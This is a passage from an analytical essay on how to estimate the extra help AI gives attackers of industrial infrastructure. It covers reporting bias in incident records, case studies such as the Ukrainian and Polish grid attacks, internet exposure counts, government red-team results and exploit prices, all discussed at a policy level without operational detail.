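With eight industrial attacks, the method would probably fail completely. It needs reasonably independent lists, but security companies study each other's discoveries. If two companies both reported the same eight attacks, the formula would estimate a total of 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, suggesting that none were missing, however many had gone unnoticed.

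Compulsory reporting does not fully solve this problem. UK regulations require operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly affect their service. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to collect the numbers for 2024. They found 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 incidents in its more serious categories over a mostly overlapping twelve-month period. Some of the difference may reflect the centre's wider remit. The water regulator for England and Wales had eight cyber reports, five of them below the legal threshold, but refused to describe the attacks, citing national security. The energy sector reported no incidents, but by the Poisson formula, a count of zero in one year is compatible with a true average as high as 3.7 a year.

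A law like this would not supply the denominator even if everyone complied, because it covers only incidents that disrupt a service. It would not cover an intruder who spends a year studying a substation and then gives up.

### Which attacks become public

More cases would not solve the problem if they reached the public in the same selective way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters an incident must pass to appear in a public database, from detection to the database's own definitions. The paper concerns failures of AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. If one kind of attack had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of six filters and another had a 60 per cent chance, 26 per cent of the first kind would reach the record and fewer than 5 per cent of the second, a more than fivefold difference.

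The most obvious filter on known industrial attacks is whether they had an effect. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) cautions that operationally visible OT incidents may be more likely to enter the public database of cyber events it uses than smaller events elsewhere. A blackout is hard to hide, but a failed attempt to cause one may never become known outside the company. This makes attacks look more reliable than they are and leaves the cost of failures out of the baseline. If an attempt costs $1 million and one in five succeeds, attackers spend $5 million per success, but someone studying only the successful attempt would count $1 million. The filter also favours fast campaigns, because they give defenders less time to discover them, so successful campaigns will tend to be shorter than attempts as a whole.

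Other cases become public because someone caught the attackers or recognised their work. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), the announcement of its annual review, reports that 30 per cent of its incident response cases began with operational problems that the owners could not explain. It adds that 82 per cent of organisations lacked clear criteria for when such problems should lead to a cyber investigation. Dragos sells monitoring for these networks, so it has an interest in this message, but some companies probably do repair the damage without suspecting an attack. Attackers who work quietly are more likely to escape notice, so the public cases can leave out the most skilled ones. The first public description of the sabotage tool fast16 came 21 years after its first known components.

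A third filter is whether the attackers left malware behind for security companies to analyse. The companies also need a case to be interesting enough to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that these companies' public reports are largely marketing. They expected the companies to favour unusual methods, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Of the 629 commercial reports they collected from 2009 to 2018, only 82 discussed threats to civil society groups, which can rarely afford such companies' services. Reports by independent researchers described attacks by several governments that the commercial reports did not mention.

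The study did not test industrial attacks, and a power company is a much more attractive customer than a small charity. But a preference for unusual methods would still make an attack with purpose-built malware more likely to enter the record than one in which somebody guessed a password and opened a valve. Attacks that live off the land, using legitimate tools already in the victim's network, would also be less likely to enter it. Dragos found that 56 per cent of penetration tests abused such tools without setting off an alert. The record therefore overstates how much programming an attack requires. Some manual attacks do become famous, including the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, in which people did the switching by hand.

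Geography affects the record in a less predictable way. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* notes that most companies publishing details of state-backed hacking groups have been Western, although Russia's Kaspersky also does so and Chinese companies are starting to. Ginter and colleagues excluded some incidents because they lacked access to reports in certain languages or regions, and they think many others went unreported in censored conflict zones. The record understates what the best attackers can do if the missing attacks are mainly well-funded Western operations, but it overstates what an attack requires if they are mainly simple attacks on poorly protected equipment.

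These filters can make a baseline overstate the skill an attack requires and understate what experts spend per success. In a hypothetical example, expert teams make 20 attempts at $2 million each and succeed in ten, while modest groups make 80 attempts at $50,000 each and succeed in four. Security companies publish reports on eight of the expert successes and on no other attempts. An analyst reading those reports would conclude that a successful attack takes an expert team and $2 million. Once failures are included, the experts spent $4 million per success and the modest groups spent $1 million. The analyst would also take the modest groups' chance of success to be zero, when it was one in 20, and might conclude that AI had created a danger that already existed.

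The published cases rarely show whether attackers used only what they needed, so assuming that they did does not help either. Ginter and colleagues expect state teams to choose the cheapest tools that will do the job, because an expensive tool loses its value once defenders have seen it. If they are right, the recorded effort is closer to the minimum needed than a wasteful attacker's would be, and states have much greater capabilities that they have not yet revealed. Probably some state teams are this economical and others are wasteful.

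Selection would matter less for comparing trends if the share of attacks that become public stayed constant. If one attack in ten became public both before and after attackers had AI, a doubling of attacks would still double the known cases. But if AI helped attackers hide, so that only one attack in 20 became public, the number of known cases would not change despite the same doubling.

Delays in reporting create a similar error. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes an analysis of breach reports to eight US states, which found that larger breaches took longer to report. If serious industrial attacks follow the same pattern, the record will always show too few of them in the most recent years, when attackers have had capable AI.

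### What a single case can prove

Individual cases can still be useful. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, rejects the idea that a single case cannot contribute to scientific knowledge because nobody can generalise from it. One genuine exception disproves a general claim, even if the exception is not typical. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) says that security case studies demonstrate what sorts of attacks are possible, but stresses that they are only examples.

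In Kyiv in 2016, attackers took 16 days to get from a machine connected to the control network to a blackout. If the dates are right, this one case disproves any claim that this stage takes at least a month without AI. If an AI-assisted team later covered the same stage in 16 days, its speed alone would not show that AI had made anything new possible.

But the case does not show that 16 days is typical, or that another team could match it. These attackers had probably been in the office network for months and had malware ready to use. Nor does it show that 16 days is the minimum, since a better-prepared team might have needed only a weekend. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on what that attack required at that time, because whatever the attackers had was enough. Stuxnet, which relied on replica equipment and unpatched Windows flaws, shows one way to damage centrifuges at Natanz,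 but it doesn't rule out a way that needed fewer resources.

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence of what an attack requires. TRITON's attackers made a coding error, but their skills and resources may still have been adequate, and the same team might have succeeded on its next attempt.

A single case also has to contradict the exact claim it is used to refute. FrostyGoop disproves the claim that cutting off heating in a city always takes elaborate malware, but not the claim that only a state could do it, because the attackers may have worked for one. Ginter and colleagues describe two smaller incidents from 2025, in which attackers misoperated a Norwegian dam for several hours and caused a short outage at a Polish hydroelectric plant. Both attacks were apparently low-tech and exploited control equipment exposed to the internet. If so, either one refutes the claim that attackers need advanced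 tools to produce any physical effect. Neither shows how often such an attempt would work, or whether a similar attacker could black out a city.

A single case is therefore most useful to an uplift estimate as a limit on what an analyst can credit to AI. If people have already carried out an attack without AI, a model that helps them repeat it has not made the attack possible, though it may have made it cheaper or opened it to more people. Measuring that change requires typical costs and success rates, which analysts cannot get from the eight cases.

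## How targets and attack methods have changed since the recorded cases

A baseline taken from a past attack applies only to the time of that attack. Attackers have since gained easier targets and better free tools, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, while some operators have improved their defences. Comparing an AI-assisted attack in 2026 directly with one of the recorded cases would attribute the effects of all these changes to AI.

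### Separating AI from the trend

Suppose an attack took 24 months to prepare in 2011, and preparation time without AI has halved every five years since. By 2026, the same attack would take 3 months to prepare without AI. If an attacker with AI needs one month, the uplift is a factor of 3. An analyst using the 2011 baseline would report a factor of 24, which is eight times too high, and would credit AI with saving 23 months instead of 2.

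The answer depends heavily on the assumed trend.

| Preparation time without AI since 2011 | Baseline in 2026 | Uplift if AI-assisted attack takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled every 15 years | 48 months | 48 |
| Did not change | 24 months | 24 |
| Halved every ten years | 8.5 months | 8.5 |
| Halved every five years | 3 months | 3 |
| Halved every three years | 0.75 months | 0.75 (AI slowed the attack) |

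The historical cases can't show which row is right. Take the seven hypothetical campaigns used earlier, whose lengths had a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. Spread them evenly over 15 years and let that standard deviation be the scatter around the trend. A halving every five years is a slope of −0.14 a year on this scale. The uncertainty in the fitted slope is:

- margin of error: 2.571 × 1/√175 ≈ 0.19, where 2.571 is the multiplier for seven campaigns and 175 is the sum of the squared distances of their dates from the average date
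- 95 per cent interval: −0.14 ± 0.19, or −0.33 to +0.06

Even if the estimate were exactly right, the data would fit both a halving every two years and a doubling every 12 years. If the baseline started at 24 months, it could now be anywhere from five days to more than four years.

Using only recent cases would avoid this problem, but recent attackers may have used AI. The ideal baseline is a recent attack carried out without AI, but it is becoming hard to be sure that an attacker didn't use it.

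### Equipment within reach of the internet

Control equipment connected directly to the internet is easier to attack, so its spread could lower the baseline a good deal. In *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces*, Leverett (2011) found many such systems at a time when vendors and owners often denied that they existed. Softpedia puts the count at 10,358. By early 2026 there were about 134,000, according to the *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) from Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices.

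Exposure counts from different scanners disagree widely even for the same period, so they don't establish that exposure has grown thirteenfold. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found 68,243 devices by searching for 15 industrial protocols. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) also tracked 15 protocols and found around 180,000 internet addresses a month. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Many others probably control heating and lighting in ordinary buildings, since one of the two most common protocols in Umbelino's data belongs to a building-management product.

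Counts by the same scanner are safer to compare, and they show much slower growth. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the number of exposed systems rose by about 30,000 between 2021 and 2024 in data from two scanning services, but Censys counted only 4 per cent more in early 2026 than in 2024. Umbelino's count across 13 protocols peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. The security company Forescout found that the number of exposed controllers from Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer, fell by 47 per cent, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026.

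Remote access has also become harder to track. About 70 per cent of the systems Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks. Many pump houses and wells can be connected only by cellular modem, which the owner or a contractor installs and which may never appear in an inventory. A researcher who finds the device often can't tell whose it is, so can warn only the phone company.

How much this lowers the baseline depends on how particular the attacker is about the target. An exposed pump controller a thousand kilometres away is no use to someone who wants to black out a specific city, but someone content to disrupt any water company can search for one that is easy to reach. Search engines for connected devices have made such searches easy since the late 2000s, and Rodda and Mavroudis note that some now use machine learning to recognise control screens in screenshots. An attacker who relies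 on one of those is using AI without using a chatbot, which makes "without AI" even harder to define.

### Work that attackers can reuse

Attackers can now reuse more of their work from one attack to the next. Umbelino points out that more than 500 hardware vendors use the same control software, CODESYS, and that companies installing equipment tend to repeat their mistakes at every site. A method worked out at one site can therefore be used at many others with little extra work. Cary and Cebul's warning that plant knowledge transfers poorly still holds for attacks that depend on the plant, such as pushing a chemical process into a dangerous state, but locking operators out of a controller works in much the same way wherever that controller is installed.

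Attackers can also study each other's malware. Rodda and Mavroudis mention that researchers have found samples in public databases that abuse one of the grid protocols Industroyer used. They also found exposed devices with known, critical flaws left unpatched for years. Someone attacking one of these devices doesn't have to discover a new flaw the way Stuxnet's developers did.

### More groups willing to act

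For a long time, hardly anyone attacked the exposed devices. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 of them and observed that the attacks researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had yet to happen. Attacks began in earnest three years later. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, some of them at American water utilities, according to figures from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs*. The group got in with default passwords. Umbelino reports that it later wrote its own malware and moved on to Rockwell controllers.

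A larger wave followed in the summer of 2026. In late July, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Cheek, 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*). In Braham, they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant. By the end of the month, the FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states, and CyberScoop soon put the number at 12. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* lists pressure loss and flooding among the effects. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses so that operators lost contact with their controllers. Forescout judged that the attackers could have caused the reported effects without exploiting any software flaw.

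Guessing a default password was no harder in 2015 than in 2023. The difference was probably that some groups, several of them linked to governments in open conflict, decided to do it. The number of attacks can therefore rise sharply even if no attack has become easier, and an analyst who saw only the rise might attribute it to AI. The 2026 wave is particularly confusing because US officials also warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common industrial device.

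New entrants can also distort the typical duration of an attack. Suppose the record for one period consists of ten state campaigns of 12 months each. The next period has ten more like them, plus 30 one-week attacks on exposed controllers. The median falls from 12 months to one week, although no group has become faster.

### What defenders have improved

Better defences move the baseline in the opposite direction. The fall in exposed Rockwell controllers suggests that some owners have disconnected them. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* found that exposure fell between June 2025 and March 2026 for all four products it tracked, by 2.8 to 30.9 per cent. Exposure fell least for Unitronics controllers, which CyberAv3ngers had already attacked. Europe's share of all exposed systems dropped from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026. Censys suggests that new EU security rules may have contributed,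 but says its data can't establish that.

Smaller utilities are also starting to monitor their control networks. The American Public Power Association has awarded more than $14 million in government-backed funding to 32 utilities, according to Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*. But many more utilities have received nothing, and industrial equipment often stays in service for 20 to 30 years. According to Umbelino, nearly all the protocols in his study have secure versions, but few operators have adopted them.

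The change in attack difficulty since 2010 probably varies from plant to plant. If a plant hasn't been updated since then, attackers' methods have improved for 15 years while its defenses have not, so attacking it should be much easier now. An attack may take longer than it did in 2010 if the plant has good monitoring and a properly separated control network. A single average trend for all infrastructure would be wrong for both kinds of plant.

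### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

Attacks in Poland on a single day, 29 December 2025, show how wide this range has become. In snow and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, covers all of these targets except the smaller heat and power plant.

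The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through remote-access gateways that required only a password, and many of the controllers inside still had default passwords. They disabled the equipment that connected the farms to the grid operator. The operator could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

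The larger heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, was better defended. Intruders had been active in its network between March and July and again towards the end of the year, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that they were the same people. On 29 December the intruders tried to destroy the data on the plant's computers. Security software stopped the destructive program on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and a modified version failed later that day.

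CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers got from a compromised wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to reach remote equipment. They began scanning the network on 18 December and found one of the plant's controllers, which had a default password. On 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The staff reacted quickly, and customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

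The same attackers ended both intrusions on the same date. One may have lasted nine months and the other took 11 days, and only the shorter one interrupted a physical process. How well each plant was defended evidently mattered more than the year. In 2016, attackers in Kyiv needed 16 days to get from a machine connected to the control network to a blackout. The five-day difference is well within ordinary variation, and the attackers in the Polish case may have been ready earlier and waited so that they could strike everywhere at once.

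The Polish case is also a doubtful baseline for attacks without AI. CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote one function in the program used against the manufacturer. The function was slower than overwriting each file in full, so AI seems to have contributed little, but nobody knows what else the attackers used it for.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska attributed them to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. An analyst would need to resolve this disagreement to know how much experience an 11-day attack requires.

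### Living off the land

The intruders in Poland did part of their reconnaissance with programs that come with Windows, which made them harder to detect. This is called living off the land, and in an industrial attack it can also mean using the control software itself, as the attackers behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout did with the power companies' own controls. The method isn't new, but attackers have used it in some of the most important recent intrusions.

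In October 2022, a Ukrainian city lost power during a wave of Russian missile strikes. The security company Mandiant attributed the outage to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, report that the attackers had been in the victim's network since at least June and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October they used a program supplied with that system to send it commands, which probably opened circuit breakers at substations. They could do this because the victim was running an outdated version of the software. The manufacturer had switched off the relevant feature by default in 2014.

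Proska and colleagues estimated that Sandworm may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. This is one of the few published development times for any attack on a power grid, so risk modellers may well use it, but the evidence for it is thin. The two months are the gap between Sandworm's possible first access to the SCADA system and 23 September, the date on one of its files. Sandworm could have spent only two weeks of that time on the task, or could have already known the software from earlier work. The estimate also doesn't cover how many people were involved.

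If the file's date is right, part of the attack was ready 17 days before the outage. The investigators thought Sandworm might have been waiting for a particular moment, but they lacked enough evidence to judge whether there was a link to the missile strikes. The attack took four months counting from June, or two months counting only the industrial development, but neither figure is necessarily the minimum time it required.

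Mandiant's investigators also concluded that living off the land probably reduced the time and resources Sandworm needed. This is plausible, since writing a short list of commands takes less work than building malware that can communicate in four grid protocols. The size of the reduction is unknown because nobody knows how long the original Industroyer took to develop.

### Volt Typhoon's years of access

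The other major example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners, says the group is preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The group often gets in through flaws in routers, firewalls and similar devices. Once inside, its operators rarely use malware. They type commands by hand, log in with stolen passwords and delete selected logs. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when logins would look suspicious.

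The investigators found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. At one water utility, it spent nine months moving between servers until it reached one next to the control network. That server held saved connections that could have led to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In one confirmed case, the group stole diagrams and documents about SCADA systems, relays and switchgear. It also spent about ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. Dragos, which was installing monitoring equipment there, confirmed that the intruders had been moving around near the utility's OT.

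These durations can't serve as preparation times, because an intruder who wants to be able to act in a future war has to keep access until the war comes, however quickly they prepare. CISA observed that after the group obtained legitimate accounts, it did little except study the network and return to steal current passwords. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. If AI halved the work of each visit, the intrusion would last just as long.

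Volt Typhoon hasn't caused any physical effect in the cases CISA describes, so nobody knows whether its preparations would have been enough to cause one. They do show that attackers can spend months studying a target without any purpose-built industrial malware.

### AI's help moves from writing malware to reading networks

When attackers use the victim's own tools, writing malware is no longer a large part of the work. They still have to work out which machines matter, how the operators run the plant and what a given command will do. This changes the value of AI to them, as a hypothetical division of labour shows.

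| | Attack with custom malware | Living off the land |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 12 person-months | 1 |
| Understanding the network and plant | 8 | 8 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |
| Uplift if AI does three-quarters of the malware writing | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Uplift if AI does three-quarters of the understanding | 1.3 | 1.9 |

A model that is good at writing malware gives substantial uplift for the older kind of attack but almost none for the newer kind. Understanding the target is a larger share of the work in the newer kind, so skill at interpreting network data and engineering documents gives more uplift there. An analyst who assumed the same division of labour as in Industroyer would therefore worry about malware writing instead of interpretation.

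Some evidence suggests that attackers struggle to understand the systems they target. Microsoft, quoted by CISA, noticed that some of Volt Typhoon's commands looked exploratory, with operators adjusting and repeating them several times. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers failed to connect to some of the motor controls, most likely because they hadn't finished their reconnaissance. A language model could plausibly have helped in both cases. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Other experts in the article agree that AI reduces the time and expertise this takes. None offers a measurement, and several work for companies that sell security products, but their account fits what investigators have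 found.

The need to stay hidden limits how much AI can speed up learning about the target. A model can read a thousand stolen diagrams overnight on the attacker's own computer, but querying a thousand machines in the victim's network that quickly would risk an alarm. An attacker who works only during office hours to avoid notice also loses much of AI's speed advantage. AI probably helps most with studying documents the attacker has already stolen, but some facts about a plant may not be written down.

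### Fewer traces to reconstruct

Custom malware gives investigators useful evidence. Symantec could guess at the size of Stuxnet's team from the code, and ESET could see which protocols Industroyer supported. An attacker who types commands into the victim's own software may leave only log entries, and can often delete those.

The investigations of recent attacks have large gaps as a result. Mandiant couldn't recover the commands that caused the 2022 outage or find out how Sandworm first got in. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers damaged the controller they had used as an entry point so badly that forensic specialists recovered nothing from it. The staff then reset other controllers to get the plant running again, which erased their logs. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack.

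In that case, contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, and its owner at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated the failure as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. Had the attackers struck only this plant, the failure might have been recorded as a contractor's error. The public record may therefore become less complete as more attackers live off the land, and the missing cases would tend to be isolated attacks that took few resources and left no malware behind. If so, baselines will increasingly overstate what an attack requires, even when they include recent cases.

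### Precise damage may still need special tools

Custom tools still matter. Most of the recent attacks interrupted a service or disabled controllers, which is far easier than making a process destroy itself. Proska and colleagues observe that Russian attacks on the Ukrainian grid have become narrower since 2015 and 2016, when the attackers combined several kinds of disruption. In 2022 Sandworm seems only to have sent switching commands. The attack in Poland disabled a great deal of equipment without interrupting the farms' generation, and even that required tampered firmware and a custom data-wiping program.

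Stuxnet had to damage centrifuges while operators saw normal readings, which is much harder. An intruder typing commands into the operators' own software would struggle to do that, because the operators would see the changes and any independent safety system could still shut the process down. An attack like Stuxnet would probably still require custom software and a way to test it, so help with programming would be valuable and the older cases would be more relevant.

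Dragos is more pessimistic, but its view seems too strong. Several hacking groups are now studying how industrial processes are controlled, and the company's researchers call this "the removal of the last practical barrier" to physical consequences, as quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. But an attacker who understands a control loop still needs a way to change it that works the first time and gets past the safety system. TRITON's attackers had malware made for the exact safety device they faced, and a coding error still exposed them.

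Crude methods can sometimes do lasting damage, though. At the Israeli food producer, forcing valves open wrecked the compressors because of how that refrigeration system worked. An attacker may be able to learn from a plant's engineering documents whether it has a similar weakness, and a capable model could help with that without writing any malware.

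## Incident counts, test intrusions and prices as other baselines

Attacks like Stuxnet are rare, but ransomware stops factories every year. US government testers probe the networks of infrastructure operators and public agencies more than a hundred times a year. Engineers have also attacked small plants and a real generator as tests, and hackers sell software flaws and stolen logins. Each source measures some part of an attack without AI, and several have far more observations than the eight historical cases.

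### Incidents at industrial companies

Most of the 57 attacks with physical consequences counted in 2025 were something other than sabotage. Peterson points out that 23 were ransomware, down from 45 in 2024, and this drop accounts for most of the overall fall. Attacks by states fell from six to three, while attacks by hacktivists, who act for a political cause, rose from one to 11. Ginter and colleagues combined these two groups and reported that such attacks had doubled. Peterson rightly objects that percentages aren't useful with numbers this small. Only seven of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. By the Poisson formula, seven attacks in a year are compatible with a true annual average anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4.

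According to Ginter and colleagues, attackers historically compromised OT in only about 30 per cent of cases. In the others, companies shut a plant down as a precaution, lost office systems that production depended on, or lost a supplier or customer to an attack. For 2025, 65 per cent of public reports lacked the detail to show which of these had happened, so Ginter and colleagues stopped tracking the causes. A gang that halts a factory by encrypting its ordering system has shown that it can break into an office network, but it may know nothing about how the factory works.

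Broader incident counts are harder to interpret. Dragos tracked ransomware attacks on 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. That is over 140 victims for each of the 23 ransomware attacks with a publicly known physical effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* gives Dragos' 2024 total as 1,693, so the total nearly doubled in the year when the count of attacks with known physical effects halved. Both counts could be right, because some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, and companies have been disclosing less. But an analyst looking for an effect of AI could find a rise or a fall depending on the source.

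Dragos thinks the true number is much higher still, because companies mislabel many OT incidents as IT incidents. Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden. They cite a SANS survey in which about ten of 330 respondents (3 per cent) had suffered an outage or degradation of an engineering system within a year, from any cause, including staff mistakes. They call this a small number, but at that rate 10,000 similar organisations would suffer about 300 such incidents a year, five times the public count. Accidents and minor faults may make up most of these, so the survey can't settle whether hundreds of attacks are missing from the public count.

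The older counts provide a baseline from before attackers had capable language models. Ginter and colleagues' data go back to 2010 and show a sharp rise around 2019 to 2021, mainly because of ransomware. A new criminal business model was enough to cause that rise, so a similar one in 2026 or 2027 would not by itself indicate that AI was the cause.

### Government test intrusions

A red team is a group of security experts who attack an organisation with its permission. Unlike investigators of a real attack, they know when they started, what they tried and where they failed.

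CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) summarises 143 tests that the agency and the US Coast Guard ran between October 2022 and September 2023. The language models of that period were weak at this kind of work, so AI probably made little difference to the results. The testers most often got in through valid accounts, such as those with default passwords or those of former employees, which were behind 41 per cent of successful attempts. In 89 per cent of the Coast Guard's tests, the testers cracked passwords that gave them administrator rights over the whole Windows network.

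A risk modeller could easily misuse the 41 per cent figure. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) labels it a success rate, but the figures for all the methods of entry add up to 100 per cent, so they must be shares of the successes. If testers tried accounts 1,000 times and got in 41 times, while all other methods together worked 59 times, accounts would make up 41 per cent of successes but have a success rate of about 4 per cent. The 89 per cent is a real success rate because it is a share of tests. Neither figure includes physical effects, because the testers avoid disrupting operations.

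CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one test at a US infrastructure operator in much more detail. The red team had about three months and no prior knowledge of the operator's technology. It sent tailored emails to 13 people, one of whom ran malicious files, but a security control blocked them. The team then got in through an opening left by an earlier security test. About two weeks later, it had taken over a server that controls access to the Windows network. It never found a path to the network that held the OT devices. It reached a screen for monitoring alarms and system status, but found no way to compromise the equipment behind it before time ran short.

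These timings are partly artificial. CISA told the operator about the vulnerability the team had used, which prompted a search that removed much of the team's access over several weeks. Later the defenders agreed to watch without intervening, and staff who knew about the test told the team which parts of the network to target. Real intruders don't get that help, but they also don't have to warn anyone or finish in three months.

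An earlier test, in 2022, also ended at a deadline. CISA (2023) describes the target as a large infrastructure organisation with mature security. The red team moved between several of the organisation's sites. CISA says extra login checks kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and it had a workable plan against a second but no time to carry it out.

An unfinished test is still useful because it gives a lower limit on what an attack requires, while a successful one gives an upper limit. The team in the three-month test would have needed more than three months to reach that operator's OT network, if it could have reached it at all. Medical researchers routinely combine the two kinds of limit because some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Two tests are too few to estimate typical intrusion times this way, but analysts could do it if CISA published the dates on which each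 of its red teams reached each stage.

Ransomware response times give a rough measure of how long a real attacker has. Dragos reports that industrial organisations took an average of 42 days to detect and contain ransomware in OT, compared with five days for those with comprehensive monitoring. Companies that buy such monitoring probably have better security in other ways too, which may explain part of the difference. Ransomware attackers also reveal themselves to demand payment, so an intruder who stays hidden would usually have longer.

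### Testbeds and the Aurora generator test

Red teams stop short of the physical process, and researchers use testbeds to study how attacks affect it. One of the best known is SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design with six stages and an output of about 19 litres of clean water a minute. Its first released dataset covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks on the plant's sensors, pumps and valves.

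The 36 attacks are more than four times the number of historical cases, and researchers recorded every measurement. But all of them were on one plant, and the people who designed them had its documentation and full access to it. The attacks show how a process responds to a bad command and whether a detector detects it, but not how long an outsider would take to work out which command to send. A 2016 contest at the plant came closer to testing that, since six outside teams attacked it, but they had an online training round beforehand and nobody was trying to force them out of the system.

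The most famous physical test, now called the Aurora test, involved only one generator. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory attacked a 27-tonne diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid. Within about three minutes, it was smoking and wrecked. The test proved that someone who controls the right switch can destroy heavy machinery without touching it.

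The engineers in the 2007 Aurora test had chosen the generator, understood its protection and controlled the equipment legitimately, so their three minutes is no baseline for an attack on a power station. The Kyiv attackers of 2016 had to do all the preparatory work themselves, and their relay tool still failed. Aurora removes one uncertainty from an uplift estimate. It showed that the physical effect was possible without AI, so that possibility can't be counted as uplift.

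### Contests and prices

Hacking contests measure skill at finding flaws in industrial software. Pwn2Own, which pays for previously unknown flaws, held its first industrial edition in Miami in 2020. It paid $400,000 for 26 flaws in 2022 and $153,500 for 27 in 2023. The average award fell from about $15,400 to $5,700, but awards depend on the organisers' rules and on which products the contestants choose, so the fall doesn't show that the work became almost three times easier. Time on stage is just as misleading as a measure of difficulty, because contestants prepare their attacks beforehand. The results also leave out people who looked for a flaw and found none.

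Better evidence exists on how long it takes to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws. Once someone had found a usable flaw, the median time to write a working exploit was 22 days. This is a real pre-AI duration from a decent sample, but it leaves out the search for the flaw and is weak evidence about industrial equipment.

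An exploit's price can be far higher than the cost of the labour needed to make it. At $15,000 a month, 22 days of one person's time costs about $11,000. In 2019 the exploit dealer Zerodium advertised payments of up to $1 million for one kind of Windows exploit. The difference reflects failed searches, rare skill and the buyer's wish for exclusive use of the flaw. The price is a fair estimate of the baseline cost for an attacker who has to buy an exploit, but it overstates the cost for a team that writes its own.

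Access to company networks is much cheaper. Criminals known as access brokers break in and sell the access to others. According to CISA's summary of its 2023 tests, these brokers have become more common as profits rise. The security company KELA counted more than 1,000 offers between July 2020 and June 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The median price was $1,000 and the average was $5,400.

The price of access also limits how much AI can save an attacker. If the attacker would accept any of several companies as a target and can buy access to one for $1,000, a model that breaks in for free saves at most $1,000. This limit doesn't apply when the attacker needs one particular water company and nobody is selling access to it.

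Google's figures, which Ginter and colleagues reproduce, show attackers using between 63 and 100 previously unknown flaws each year from 2021 to 2025. Ginter and colleagues take the lack of a clear trend as a sign that the most advanced attacks have not become much more sophisticated. The figures are weak evidence about attacks on infrastructure, because default passwords were enough to open many of the Polish controllers.

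### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators have an even smaller sample of disasters, because reactor cores almost never suffer damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also scores events that could have led to core damage but didn't, which it calls accident sequence precursors. A review committee recommended this approach in 1978, and an inquiry into the following year's Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion.

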